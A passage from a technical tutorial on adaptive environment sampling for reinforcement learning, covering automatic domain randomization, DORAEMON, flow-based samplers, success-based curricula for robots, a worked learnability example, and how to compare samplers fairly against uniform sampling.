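Two hypothetical environments each offer one choice between actions A and B, which the agent currently picks equally often. In one, A always succeeds and B always fails. In the other, a coin toss decides the outcome whatever the agent does. The agent updates by REINFORCE, with its predicted return of 0.5 subtracted from the actual return. A single episode gives a gradient with a squared length of 0.125 in both environments, so PACE would score them equally. But every episode in the first environment pushes the policy towards A, while episodes in the second push it either way at random and cancel out over time. If the gradient is averaged over eight episodes, its expected squared length falls to about 0.016 for the coin toss but stays at 0.125 for the first environment.

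This weakness was known from supervised learning. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) used the same first-order argument to score training tasks by the squared length of the gradient, and warned that the score favours tasks whose loss has a higher variance. Yuan and colleagues correctly argue that their score avoids the extra noise of re-testing the agent, but the update itself is still noisy. How much harm this noise does in practice is an open question. PACE did well in Craftax, where long episodes and many kinds of enemies probably make gradients noisy, but the researchers did not test it in environments where luck decides the outcome.

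The sampler can remove most of the problem by splitting the episodes from an environment into two halves, calculating a gradient from each, and using the dot product of the two as the score. If the halves are independent, their noise cancels on average and the expected score is ‖g‖², which is zero for the coin toss. Graves and colleagues similarly measured the effect of an update on a second sample from the same task. The dot product needs no extra simulator steps, but each half contains fewer episodes, so single scores will vary more and are worth averaging over several visits.

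## Widening the training range as the agent improves

Samplers based on regret, learning progress or learnability all favour environments the agent has not mastered. Another approach starts with an environment the agent can handle and adds harder ones only when it copes with those it already has. Designers then don't need to know the right range in advance. If difficulty rises gradually, the agent also meets few impossible environments, because it has to master slightly easier ones first.

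### Moving one boundary at a time

The best-known version is automatic domain randomization, from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. It draws each parameter uniformly between two bounds, as uniform domain randomization does, but the bounds move during training. At the start, both equal the value that the researchers measured on the real robot, so there is only one environment. Training then repeats these steps:

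1. With a fixed probability, run a boundary test. Otherwise, draw every parameter from its current range and run an ordinary training episode.
2. For a boundary test, pick one parameter at random and toss a coin to choose its lower or upper bound. Set the parameter to that bound and draw the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the agent and store its performance, here the number of goals it reaches in the episode, in a list that belongs to that bound.
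4. When the list holds m results, average them and empty it. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the bound outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a lower threshold, move the bound inwards.

The agent also trains on the boundary tests, so they are only partly overhead. The pseudocode in OpenAI's paper adds the step to whichever bound passed its test. This widens the range at an upper bound but would narrow it at a lower one, so an implementation has to subtract the step from lower bounds.

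Active Domain Randomization moves away from its reference environment as soon as it finds environments that look different, whereas automatic domain randomization moves away only as fast as the agent's performance allows. Automatic domain randomization can be slow when there are many parameters. Fifty parameters have 100 bounds, so at m = 100 tests per bound, it takes 10,000 boundary tests to give each bound one chance to move.

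OpenAI's researchers track the width of the ranges by their entropy:

entropy = (1/d) Σᵢ log(upperᵢ − lowerᵢ)

where d is the number of parameters. The unit is nats per dimension, and a rise of 0.1 means that the ranges have become about 10% wider on (geometric) average. Entropy treats all parameters alike, so widening the range of an irrelevant parameter raises it as much as widening the range of friction.

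### The block and the Rubik's cube

The researchers first tested the method on a robot hand that had to turn a block to one random orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the real hand:

| Training ranges | Entropy | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
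| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between a policy trained on hand-set ranges and one trained on the "large" automatic ranges. Both trained for about 14 days with the same settings, and the automatic ranges ended up at least 1.6 times as wide on average. The policy trained on hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation, where the test ranges were very similar to its training ranges, but far worse on the robot. An older policy trained on the same hand-set ranges had averaged 18.8 successes on OpenAI's earlier hardware but only 4.0 after the team changed the hand and the simulator, so those ranges had probably suited one particular setup.

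The other rows are weaker evidence that width itself helps. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, so the wider ranges also come with more training. The last two policies trained for longer still, with more computing power.

The same problem affects the Rubik's cube result, where solving a full scramble takes 43 rotations and flips. After two weeks of training, the policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves on the real robot hand, and the one trained with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. Neither got halfway through the scramble in any of 10 trials. The best policy averaged 26.8 moves, completing at least half the scramble in six trials and all of it in two. But it had trained for months, during which the team also improved the simulator and changed the network. It also relied on sensors inside the cube. With cameras alone, it averaged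 12.8 moves and never completed the full scramble.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the ranges need to grow at all. They trained new agents from scratch, each with its ranges fixed at the small, medium, large or XL setting from the block task. In simulation, the agent with growing ranges reached a high level much sooner than any of these, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges. This is good evidence that gradual widening speeds up learning, separately from the benefit of a wide final range.

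The benefit was smaller for the network that located the cube in camera images. After about 75 hours of training in each case, automatic ranges reduced its error on real images from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees for the cube's orientation and from 15.9 to 13.8 degrees for the angle of the top face. This network learned from labelled images, and a label is informative even when the image is difficult. An agent that drops the cube immediately has much less to learn from, which may be why it needs an easy start more than the network does.

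Wide ranges also suit some agents better than others. OpenAI's policy had a memory, so it could adapt during an episode. In simulation, it eventually took about four seconds to flip the cube, 1.6 seconds less than on its first flip, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. An agent without memory needs a single behaviour that works across the whole range, so it may reach its limit much earlier.

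### A minimum success rate instead of boundary tests

DORAEMON, short for Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization, is a method that Tiboni and colleagues introduced in 2023. It makes the breadth of the distribution the objective:

maximize H(p), subject to
success rate under p ≥ α
change from the previous p ≤ ε

Here p is the distribution of environment parameters and H(p) is its entropy. The developer defines what counts as success in an episode and chooses the minimum success rate α. The limit ε stops the distribution from changing too fast for the agent to follow. Each parameter has its own Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and can be narrowly peaked or uniform. The uniform distribution has the most entropy, so if the agent can maintain the success rate everywhere, training ends as ordinary uniform randomization.

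DORAEMON doesn't need separate tests at the boundaries of the training range. Its developers criticized such tests for biasing training towards the edges. But DORAEMON's success rate is an average over the whole distribution, so if the required rate is α = 0.5, an agent that always succeeds in half of the environments and always fails in the other half meets it.

Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni (2025), in *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning*, compared DORAEMON with uniform sampling on a simulated high-power laser. The agent adjusts three optical settings over 20 steps to make a pulse as intense as possible. The one varying parameter, B, controls how strongly the amplifier distorts the pulse. Laser specialists put it at about 2, so the uniform sampler drew values from 1.5 to 2.5, while DORAEMON could use values from 1 to 3.5. Both agents trained for 200,000 steps, and each had 10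 test episodes at each of three values of B. The table gives the average peak intensity as a percentage of the theoretical maximum, and how often it reached at least 80%:

| B in the test | Uniform, intensity | DORAEMON, intensity | Uniform, reached 80% | DORAEMON, reached 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 88.7% | 86.0% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2.08 | 86.1% | 85.1% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2.87 | 79.3% | 79.3% | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

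Uniform sampling was slightly better within its range, and DORAEMON may have been slightly better outside it, though a difference of two episodes in ten could easily be chance. The study provides little evidence about the curriculum itself, because the range widened so quickly. Capuano and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the final pulse reached 65% of the maximum, which the agent could manage almost anywhere, so the distribution became uniform over the whole range from 1 to 3.5 after about four of the 20 planned updates. They did not compare DORAEMON with the same kind of agent trained uniformly on that range from the start.

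### Combinations that a box cannot describe

Automatic domain randomization gives each parameter its own interval, so the training region is a box. If the box contains a light robot with weak motors and a heavy robot with strong motors, it must also contain a heavy robot with weak motors, which may be unable to stand. DORAEMON has a similar limitation because it uses a separate Beta distribution for each parameter. It can make heavy robots and weak motors rare, but it cannot make weak motors rare only when the robot is heavy.

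Suppose mass and motor strength both run from 0 to 1, and a robot can walk only if its strength is at least its mass. The solvable environments then fill half of the square of possible combinations. The largest box that contains no impossible environments covers a quarter of the square, so it leaves out half of the solvable ones. The only box that includes every solvable environment is the whole square, where half the environments are impossible. An agent that mastered every solvable environment would succeed half the time there, so DORAEMON with α = 0.5 would accept the whole square.

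Boundary tests can also miss difficult combinations of parameters. Each test sets one parameter to its limit while the others vary, so it seldom produces an environment in which many parameters are difficult at once. The agent can therefore pass every boundary test and still fail in those environments.

### Learning a distribution from the agent's returns

An earlier method can describe some of these combinations. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, favoured environments where the agent already does well. They start with a deliberately wide uniform distribution u that includes impossible settings, such as a robot with negative mass. The sampler learns a training distribution p by maximizing

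E over u of [ J(z) log p(z) ] − α KL(u ‖ p)

where J(z) is the agent's return with parameters z, rescaled so that the average is about zero. KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and α sets the penalty for departing from u. If p is a simple list of probabilities and J(z) + α is positive everywhere, the best p for a given agent is proportional to u(z)(J(z) + α). A setting with a higher return gets more practice. If J(z) + α is negative, the objective pushes the setting's probability towards zero.

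The researchers trained two simulated runners, varying one parameter at a time. For the one-legged hopper, the range of body densities shrank from 10–5,000 to 400–4,000, and the learned ranges closely matched the settings where an agent could learn from scratch. Agents trained this way performed better across the full test range than agents trained with fixed uniform sampling. With several parameters, the method used a multivariate Gaussian, which can capture correlations, such as heavier bodies paired with stronger motors, but cannot represent two separate regions or a curved one.

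The bias towards easy environments also had a drawback. When Mozifian and colleagues trained the agent only on the worst 10 of every 100 episodes, the learned range of the hopper's torso sizes extended to about 0.14 instead of 0.09. The agent also reached a high return in about half as many rounds as one that trained on its worst episodes under uniform sampling. A sampler can therefore restrict training to solvable environments while the agent learns from its worst episodes in them.

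*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, from 2025, replaces the Gaussian with a normalizing flow. This is a neural network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps, so it can represent curves, separate regions and dependencies among many parameters. The sampler and the agent together maximize

E over p of [ J(z) ] + αH(p) − β KL(p_old ‖ p)

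The first term favours environments with high returns, the second favours variety, and the third discourages sudden changes. Without the third term, the best p for a given agent is proportional to exp(J(z)/α). Monette and colleagues' sampler has the same form with regret in place of return, so the two methods use almost the same mathematics to favour opposite ends of the difficulty scale.

In each round, the agent trains on environments from the flow, and the sampler separately measures the agent's return in environments drawn uniformly from the whole range. Without these extra episodes, the flow could settle on a small region, and there would be no data showing that the agent had become able to handle others.

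The researchers compared the samplers by coverage, the percentage of uniformly drawn environments in which the agent's return passed a set threshold. They averaged over five training runs on each of six simulated tasks:

| Sampler | Cart-pole | Ant | Quadcopter | Quadruped | Humanoid | Gear insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 27.4 | 3.5 |
| Mozifian's Gaussian | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
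| Uniform | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| DORAEMON | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Automatic domain randomization | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The percentages are low because the researchers deliberately chose very wide ranges, such as a quadruped body weighing up to 200 kg. An environment in the middle of such a range can be unsolvable, which seriously handicaps a method that starts there and expands outward. The table therefore does not show how automatic domain randomization would do from a carefully measured starting point like OpenAI's.

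On a real robot that inserted gears, the flow-trained policy succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 for uniform sampling and 5 for each of the other three methods. If the flow-trained and uniform policies were equally good, the flow-trained one would lead by three or more successes about 15% of the time, so this is only mild evidence that it is better.

The flow did less well on average return over the worst tenth of environments, where uniform sampling beat it on three of the six tasks. On the quadruped, the flow covered over 20 times as many environments as uniform sampling, but its average return in the worst tenth was −2.8, compared with 0.1. Training a sampler to maximize return does little to make it choose the environments where the agent does worst.

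### Promoting and demoting simulated robots

Several robotics papers from 2026 use a simpler rule. Thousands of simulated robots train in parallel with one shared policy. Each robot has its own difficulty level, which rises after success and falls after failure.

*LoComposition* (2026) describes the version built into Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. The terrain is a grid in which each column is a type of ground, such as stairs or slopes, and each row is a level of difficulty. A robot moves up a row if it travels more than half the length of its patch of terrain, and down if it covers less than half the distance it was told to walk. The paper warns against treating the level as a universal measure of difficulty, since row 7 of the stairs may not be as hard as row 7 of the slopes. The level also depends on the commands, since a robot told to walk 2 metres on an 8-metre patch can do so perfectly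 and still not move up.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LocoWM*, used this terrain rule for a four-legged robot with wheels, together with a second rule for how fast it has to move. The second rule works separately for forward speed, sideways speed and turning:

1. Each robot has a level between 0.1 and 1 for each direction of movement. At level 0.4, its commands cover 40% of the full range.
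2. After each episode, the rule updates a running average of the reward for following commands, giving the latest episode a weight of one half.
3. If the average is above 80% of the reward's weight (60% for turning), the level rises by 0.1. If it is below 50% (30% for turning), the level falls by 0.1. Otherwise it stays the same.
4. Every 6 to 10 seconds, the robot gets a new command. In 10% of cases the command is to stand still, and in 5% it is an extreme combination of speeds.
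5. In the other 85%, the command comes from the current range. If the range has just grown, 15% of these commands come from the new strip at each end and 70% from the old range. Otherwise the draw is uniform.

In the last step, 30% of the draws come from the newly added part of the range, whatever its size. That part is half of the range when the level rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but only a tenth when it rises from 0.9 to 1. The rule therefore makes the early expansions more gradual and gives the robot extra practice on the new part after the later ones. Zhao and colleagues compared their controller with four others, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the curriculum.

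*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) trains a robot hand by giving each robot a level from 0 to 10 and using the average level to set the physics for all of them. As the average rises, gravity increases from 1% to 100% of normal, random forces on the object grow, and the tolerance for its final position tightens from 7 to 4 centimetres. Each success moves a robot up and each failure moves it down, so the average stops rising when about half the attempts succeed. Learnability also peaks at that success rate, although the rule never calculates it. The paper's ablations test the network, the hand's controls, the training objective and the wrist camera, but not the curriculum.

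Other rules settle at a different success rate. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026), a robot moves to harder terrain after three successes in a row and to easier terrain after five failures in a row, so that it keeps encountering harder terrain while successes are rare. If attempts are independent and the counts restart after each move, promotion and demotion are equally likely at a success rate of about 38%. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), a robot that passes the highest level moves to a random one, which helps it retain its skills on easier ground.

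Few papers measure how much such curricula contribute. *Co-jump* (2026) trained pairs of four-legged robots to jump together and found that success collapsed completely without a curriculum that increased gravity, and also collapsed without one for the robots' starting positions. These results show that the robots needed to begin training under easy conditions, but not that a rule based on success is better than a fixed schedule.

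*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026) is the most direct comparison of the promotion-and-demotion curriculum with hardness-seeking samplers. The benchmark covers five four-legged robots, with four sets of test terrain for each. The curriculum was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of the 20 combinations, more than any other method. ACCEL came second. The curriculum also needed no buffer, regret estimate or robot-specific settings. It was never in the top group on one robot, Spot, where a version of PAIRED led on every terrain set, but that version succeeded only 0.2% of the time on another robot. With five training runs per method, a noisy method can easily count as "not significantly worse", so the curriculum's 13 results may not all be outright wins.

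### When to expand, and what stays outside the range

Widening the range suits tasks that have a starting point known to be solvable and get harder fairly steadily from there, as with stair height or errors in a measured mass. It is especially useful when failed episodes teach the agent little and much of the range may be unsolvable. It suits mazes less well, since a set of mazes has no single boundary to push outwards. If the whole range is solvable and the agent struggles only in a few scattered places, a sampler that looks for those places should waste less practice.

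The main weakness of expansion is that its threshold can exclude conditions the agent will face. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross wet tiles with a friction of 0.3, where even a well-trained agent would succeed only 70% of the time. If the bound moves only when success reaches 80%, it might stop at a friction of 0.4. The agent then never practises on wet tiles and will probably do worse than 70% on them. The sampler's records can't be used to tell these tiles from a surface that is impossible to cross, because the bound stops moving in both cases.

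Briefly training a copy of the agent just beyond the stalled bound can help tell the two apart. If the copy improves, the threshold is too strict or the range needed more time. It is also sensible to list, before training, the conditions the agent must handle, using real measurements where they exist, and to reserve a fixed share of episodes for them wherever the bounds are. The final test should cover all of those conditions, because an agent can have a high success rate within a range it helped to set while that range still excludes the wet tiles.

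## Setting up a sampler: a worked example

Someone building a sampler has to decide which parameters vary and how far, how to score an environment, how many episodes each score needs, how to turn scores into probabilities, how many environments to draw at random regardless of score, and when to rescore. These choices affect one another, so this section works through all of them in one small example.

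### Parameters and ranges

The sampler varies parameters that could plausibly differ where the agent will be used and that nobody can measure precisely. Each one needs a range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* shows how hard it is to choose parameter ranges well. The researchers described terrain by eight parameters, such as stair height and gap width. They set the ranges on one four-legged robot, W01-TEK, so that random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. They then scaled all lengths to the size of four other robots. At full difficulty, the best method solved about 43% of random terrains on W01-TEK and 19% on a robot called Go1, but at most 5% on the other three.

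Training an agent briefly with uniform sampling, then running it in a few hundred random environments, can reveal this problem early. If the agent succeeds almost everywhere, a sampler may not help much. If it fails almost everywhere, narrower ranges may help more than a more sophisticated score. On Go1, uniform sampling over ranges shrunk to a tenth of their width gave 62% success on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. Over the full ranges, uniform sampling gave 35% and robust Prioritized Level Replay gave 46%. On types of terrain that no method had trained on, the shrunken ranges and the replay method were about equal, at 39% and 38%.

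### Five environments and three scores

In this invented example, the ranges are settled and the sampler has five environments to choose from. The agent succeeds in them 100%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 0% of the time. The last one is impossible, and a perfect agent would always succeed in the other four. The table shows how often the sampler would draw each environment if the probability were proportional to the failure rate, to the true regret, or to learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. In the last column, a fifth of the draws are uniform.

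| Environment | Success rate | Failure rate | True regret | Learnability | Learnability, 20% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| B | 0.9 | 4% | 6.7% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| C | 0.5 | 20% | 33.3% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| D | 0.1 | 36% | 60% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| E (impossible) | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The five environments have learnabilities of 0, 0.09, 0.25, 0.09 and 0. These add up to 0.43, so environment C gets 0.25/0.43, or 58.1%, of the draws.

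Sampling by failure rate uses two fifths of the practice on E, where the agent can never succeed. Sampling by true regret avoids this, but only because we know E is impossible. A sampler that assumed every environment was solvable would give E a regret of 1 and draw environments at the same rates as in the failure-rate column.

Regret and learnability differ most on D. In 100 episodes, the agent succeeds about 29 times with the regret sampler and about 50 times with the learnability sampler, which favours learnability if the agent learns mainly from success. But six of the successes with regret are in D, compared with two with learnability, so regret may be the better choice if D is the environment that matters after training. Learnability also gives B and D equal practice, although the agent has nine times as much to gain in D.

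The exact shape of the learnability curve seems to matter only moderately. When Rutherford and colleagues moved its peak in their navigation simulator, a peak at a success rate of 0.6 worked best and one at 0.99 worked badly. Giving equal scores to all environments that the agent solved only some of the time worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the regret-based samplers.

Recording the success rate is useful whichever score the sampler uses. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents with Prioritized Level Replay in a physics simulator called Kinetix, using positive value loss as the score. In the most complex set of environments, the sampler kept giving high priority to those with low success rates and low learnability. They could not have seen this from the score alone. The sampler was not necessarily the only problem,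 because limiting the size of the agent's network weights improved results considerably under the same sampling rule.

All these scores treat each environment separately. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) lists three conditions that together make it optimal to train wherever the immediate improvement is largest. All environments must matter equally, practice in one must not affect performance in the others, and that practice must not change how much the agent can learn later. A single neural network trained on every environment will usually violate the last two. In the example, practising in C might be the fastest way to improve in D, and no column of the table accounts for that.

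### Probabilities and the uniform share

In the table, probabilities are proportional to scores. The simplest alternative is to always pick the environment with the highest score, which would put all the practice in C. This is risky because scores are noisy and go out of date, so many samplers draw at random instead.

Another option is to weight environments by rank, as *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) does. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 and ties broken at random, C would get 44% of the draws, B and D 18% each, and A and E 10% each. The agent would therefore still get some practice on the impossible environment, even though its score is zero. Jiang and colleagues preferred ranks, but their evidence was mixed. Across 16 video games, ranking significantly improved test results in 10 and proportional sampling in 11, with similar average gains.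 Ranking left a smaller gap between training and test performance. Proportional sampling is reasonable for learnability, which can't exceed 0.25, but ranks are safer for scores with no upper limit.

To mix in uniform draws, choose a share u and set

P(i) = (1 − u) · sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ + u / N

where sᵢ is the score of environment i and N is the number of environments. With u = 0.2 and N = 5, each environment gets at least 4%. The 4% that goes to E is wasted. The 4% that goes to A lets the sampler notice if the agent starts to forget it. When the number of possible environments is unlimited, the uniform share consists of new random environments.

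There is no standard value for u. Monette and colleagues observe that samplers of this kind tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random environments. Rutherford and colleagues found that in mazes, making half of the training environments random was slightly better than making none random, but in their navigation simulator, the agent did better with none. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), which selects training tasks for language-model agents, uses an exploration rate of 5% or 10%. A share of 20% is a cautious place to start, and it is easy to compare with 0% and 50%.

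### After a round of training

Now suppose the agent trains for a while with the probabilities in the last column, and its success rates rise to 0.95 in B, 0.8 in C and 0.3 in D. The sampler recomputes learnability and again leaves a fifth of the draws uniform:

| Environment | New success rate | New learnability | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 20.7% | 13.1% |
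| C | 0.8 | 0.16 | 50.5% | 34.7% |
| D | 0.3 | 0.21 | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| E (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

Most of the practice has moved from C to D, although nobody gave the sampler an order of difficulty. If the sampler had kept its old scores, D would get less than half of its new share. A sampler based on failure rates would have got worse over the same period, raising E's share from 40% to 51%, because the agent now fails less often in every other environment.

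### How many episodes each score needs

A real sampler has to estimate the success rates. If it tries D ten times, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that every attempt fails, in which case D looks the same as E and gets a learnability of zero. B is equally likely to succeed all ten times and look mastered. The chance of each error falls to 12% with 20 attempts and to about 3% with 32, the number that *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* uses for each score.

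If an environment's score is too high, the sampler soon returns to it and can correct the score, but without uniform draws it never returns to an environment mistakenly scored zero. With a 20% uniform share, D still gets 4% of the draws, or about 20 attempts in the next 500 episodes, with an 88% chance of at least one success. A uniform share therefore makes it less risky to score environments from only a few episodes.

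The sampler can also treat few attempts as weak evidence. *Measure First, Then Allocate* starts each task's record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and represents the success rate by a probability distribution (a Beta distribution) instead of a single number. Applied to learnability, with s successes and f failures in n attempts, this gives an expected score of

(s + 1)(f + 1) / [(n + 2)(n + 3)]

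After ten failures in ten attempts the score is 0.07, not far below D's true value of 0.09. After 100 failures it is about 0.01. An environment the agent has never tried scores 0.17, so the sampler will tend to choose it. E also scores 0.07 after ten failures, so the method has the agent practice on some impossible environments to avoid abandoning hard ones too early.

### Why the highest scores include lucky errors

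Estimation error does more damage when a sampler picks the highest-scoring environments from a large pool. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 environments, the agent succeeds 95% of the time in 950 and half the time in the other 50. The sampler runs four episodes in each and keeps those with two successes and two failures, which have the highest possible score of 0.25. It selects about 19 of the 50 half-solved environments, but also about 13 of the 950 that the agent has nearly mastered. The sampler rarely misjudges an easy environment, but the pool contains so many that they make up about 40% of the selection. The average true learnability of the selected environments is only 0.17.

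Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, because selection favours estimates with upward errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in a different setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored better. The final version's score was higher than its accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

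The same thing happens at the bottom of a ranking. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* simulated 2,000 environments that all had a true success rate of 0.5, with four episodes in each. The worst quarter appeared to have a success rate of 0.19. Ranking the environments on one set of episodes and measuring success on another gave 0.49.

Fresh episodes remove the bias because their errors are independent of the errors that led to the selection. They are still noisy, so the sampler needs enough of them. It can collect them in two stages. In the example, it could first shortlist every environment with at least one success and one failure in four episodes, which is about 220 of the 1,000. It would then run 20 new episodes in each shortlisted environment and compute its score from those alone. Keeping only environments that score at least 0.21 would retain about 42 of the 50 half-solved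 ones and almost none of the rest. The two stages take about 8,400 episodes, compared with 20,000 for running 20 episodes in every environment.

### The cost of scoring and how often to repeat it

Sampling For Learnability can use more steps to refill its buffer than to train the agent. How many more depends on the settings, which Rutherford and colleagues varied between the three simulators below. The last of these, XLand-Minigrid, sets grid-world tasks with changing rules:

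| Simulator | Scoring steps per refill | Training steps between refills | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million | 50 × 256 × 512 = 6.6 million | 1.5 |
| Mazes | 25,000 × 2,000 = 50 million | 100 × 256 × 256 = 6.6 million | 7.6 |
| XLand-Minigrid | 40,000 × 5,070 = 203 million | 4 × 128 × 8,192 × 32 = 134 million | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, the training figure is the number of updates multiplied by the number of parallel environments and the number of steps in each environment. XLand-Minigrid has four rounds of 128 updates each.

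Despite these high ratios, a refill in the mazes took only 2.2 seconds on the researchers' graphics processors, while the training that followed took 35. Running 25,000 environments in parallel took about as long as running a few hundred. If simulation accounted for all of the computing time, a training run with the maze settings would take more than eight times as long as one with uniform sampling and the same number of training steps.

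In that case, it is better to take scores from episodes that the agent trains on anyway. The replay methods in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* do this whenever they reuse an environment, and they use only a fifth to a quarter of their steps for scoring alone. But some scores become outdated. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel found that their method improved on uniform sampling only when it used both an environment's score and the time since its last visit.

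A running record of successes and failures has a similar problem, because it mixes results from the current agent with those of weaker earlier versions. *BOTS* (2025), another method for choosing language-model tasks, gradually reduces the weight of old counts. For example, if the record multiplies its old counts by 0.8 each round and then adds ten new episodes, it levels off at the equivalent of 50 episodes. That is enough to tell D from E most of the time, and results from ten rounds ago have only about a tenth of their original weight.

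For a sampler that scores environments in separate runs, Rutherford and colleagues tested which reductions in compute harm the agents least, using three training runs per setting. Scoring fewer environments and refilling the buffer less often both made the agents worse. Halving the length of the scoring runs to 1,000 steps had only a small effect in the navigation simulator and almost none in the mazes, so the length of these runs is the first thing to cut. To choose the interval between refills, an engineer can re-run a few dozen environments from the old buffer just before replacing it. If their success rates have hardly changed, the next interval can be longer. If most of the rates are now close to 1, the agent has been training on environments it can already solve, and the next refill should come sooner.

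## Testing an adaptive sampler against uniform sampling

Once a sampler works, the next step is to test whether it trains better agents than uniform sampling does. The comparison is easy to get wrong because an adaptive sampler usually has more settings to tune, uses extra simulator steps for scoring, and may start from environments that someone picked because they are easy. Any of these differences could change the result even if the scores are useless.

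### What both samplers have to share

Both samplers should draw from the same parameter ranges and train the same agent with the same learning algorithm. Pappalardo and colleagues do this and start every adaptive sampler with 16 rounds of uniform sampling, so the methods differ only in which environments they sample after that.

An adaptive sampler can have an unfair advantage even when both samplers use the same parameter ranges. ACCEL, for example, starts with easy environments, while a uniform draw over eight parameters rarely produces one. A second baseline can separate the effect of easy practice from the effect of adapting to the agent. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* includes a baseline that draws terrain uniformly and then scales it down by a random fraction, which gives a mixture of easy and hard terrain without using the agent's results.

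A fair comparison also depends on how much each method is tuned. Rutherford and colleagues tuned the learning algorithm under uniform sampling and kept those settings for every other method, which if anything favours uniform sampling. In their navigation simulator, they used 60 tuning runs for their own method, Sampling For Learnability, 90 for Prioritized Level Replay and 270 for ACCEL, so extra tuning does not explain why their method won. The final test should use environments that played no part in the tuning, because the best of 90 noisy results is partly due to luck.

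Each method also needs several training runs with different random seeds, and averages over those runs can mislead. On one robot in the quadruped benchmark, a version of PAIRED had a mean success rate of 70%, with a standard deviation of 26 points over five runs. The best method reached 91%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Uniform sampling on easy terrain reached 90% with little variation between runs, and it was significantly worse than the best method. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

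Many papers report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results and discards the top and bottom quarters (*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2025). This keeps one unusual run from deciding the comparison, but it can also hide failures. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ACCEL agents on ten hand-made mazes. The interquartile mean was nearly perfect, but the ordinary mean was 84% and success in one maze was only 28%. Anyone who plans to deploy a single agent should look at the individual runs.

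### Equal updates, equal steps or equal time

Robust Prioritized Level Replay needs extra simulator steps to score new environments. If p is the replay rate, each batch of training episodes comes with (1 − p)/p batches of scoring episodes on average. At p = 0.5, each training batch comes with one scoring batch, so the method uses twice as many simulator steps per update as plain replay. Robust ACCEL adds another batch to score the edited environments, so it uses three times as many steps as plain replay.

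How much time the extra steps take depends on the simulator. Rutherford and colleagues measured these times for complete training runs on one graphics processor:

| Sampler | Robot navigation | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 42 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 42 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Robust Prioritized Level Replay | 84 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Robust ACCEL | 98 minutes | 34 minutes |
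| Sampling For Learnability | 46 minutes | 29 minutes |

Robust ACCEL took more than twice as long as uniform sampling in the navigation simulator but only about 20% longer in the mazes.

The choice of budget can change the winner. Liu and Chen compared methods after equal numbers of policy updates. On their ten mazes, 20,000 updates took about 50 hours with uniform sampling and about 100 hours with either replay method. They also ran a shorter experiment of 10,000 updates, which should have taken the replay methods about 50 hours. Putting the two together gives a rough comparison at equal time:

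| Sampler | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates | About 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 18% | 66% | 66% |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 34–38% | 79% | 34–38% |
| ACCEL | 56% | 84% | 56% |

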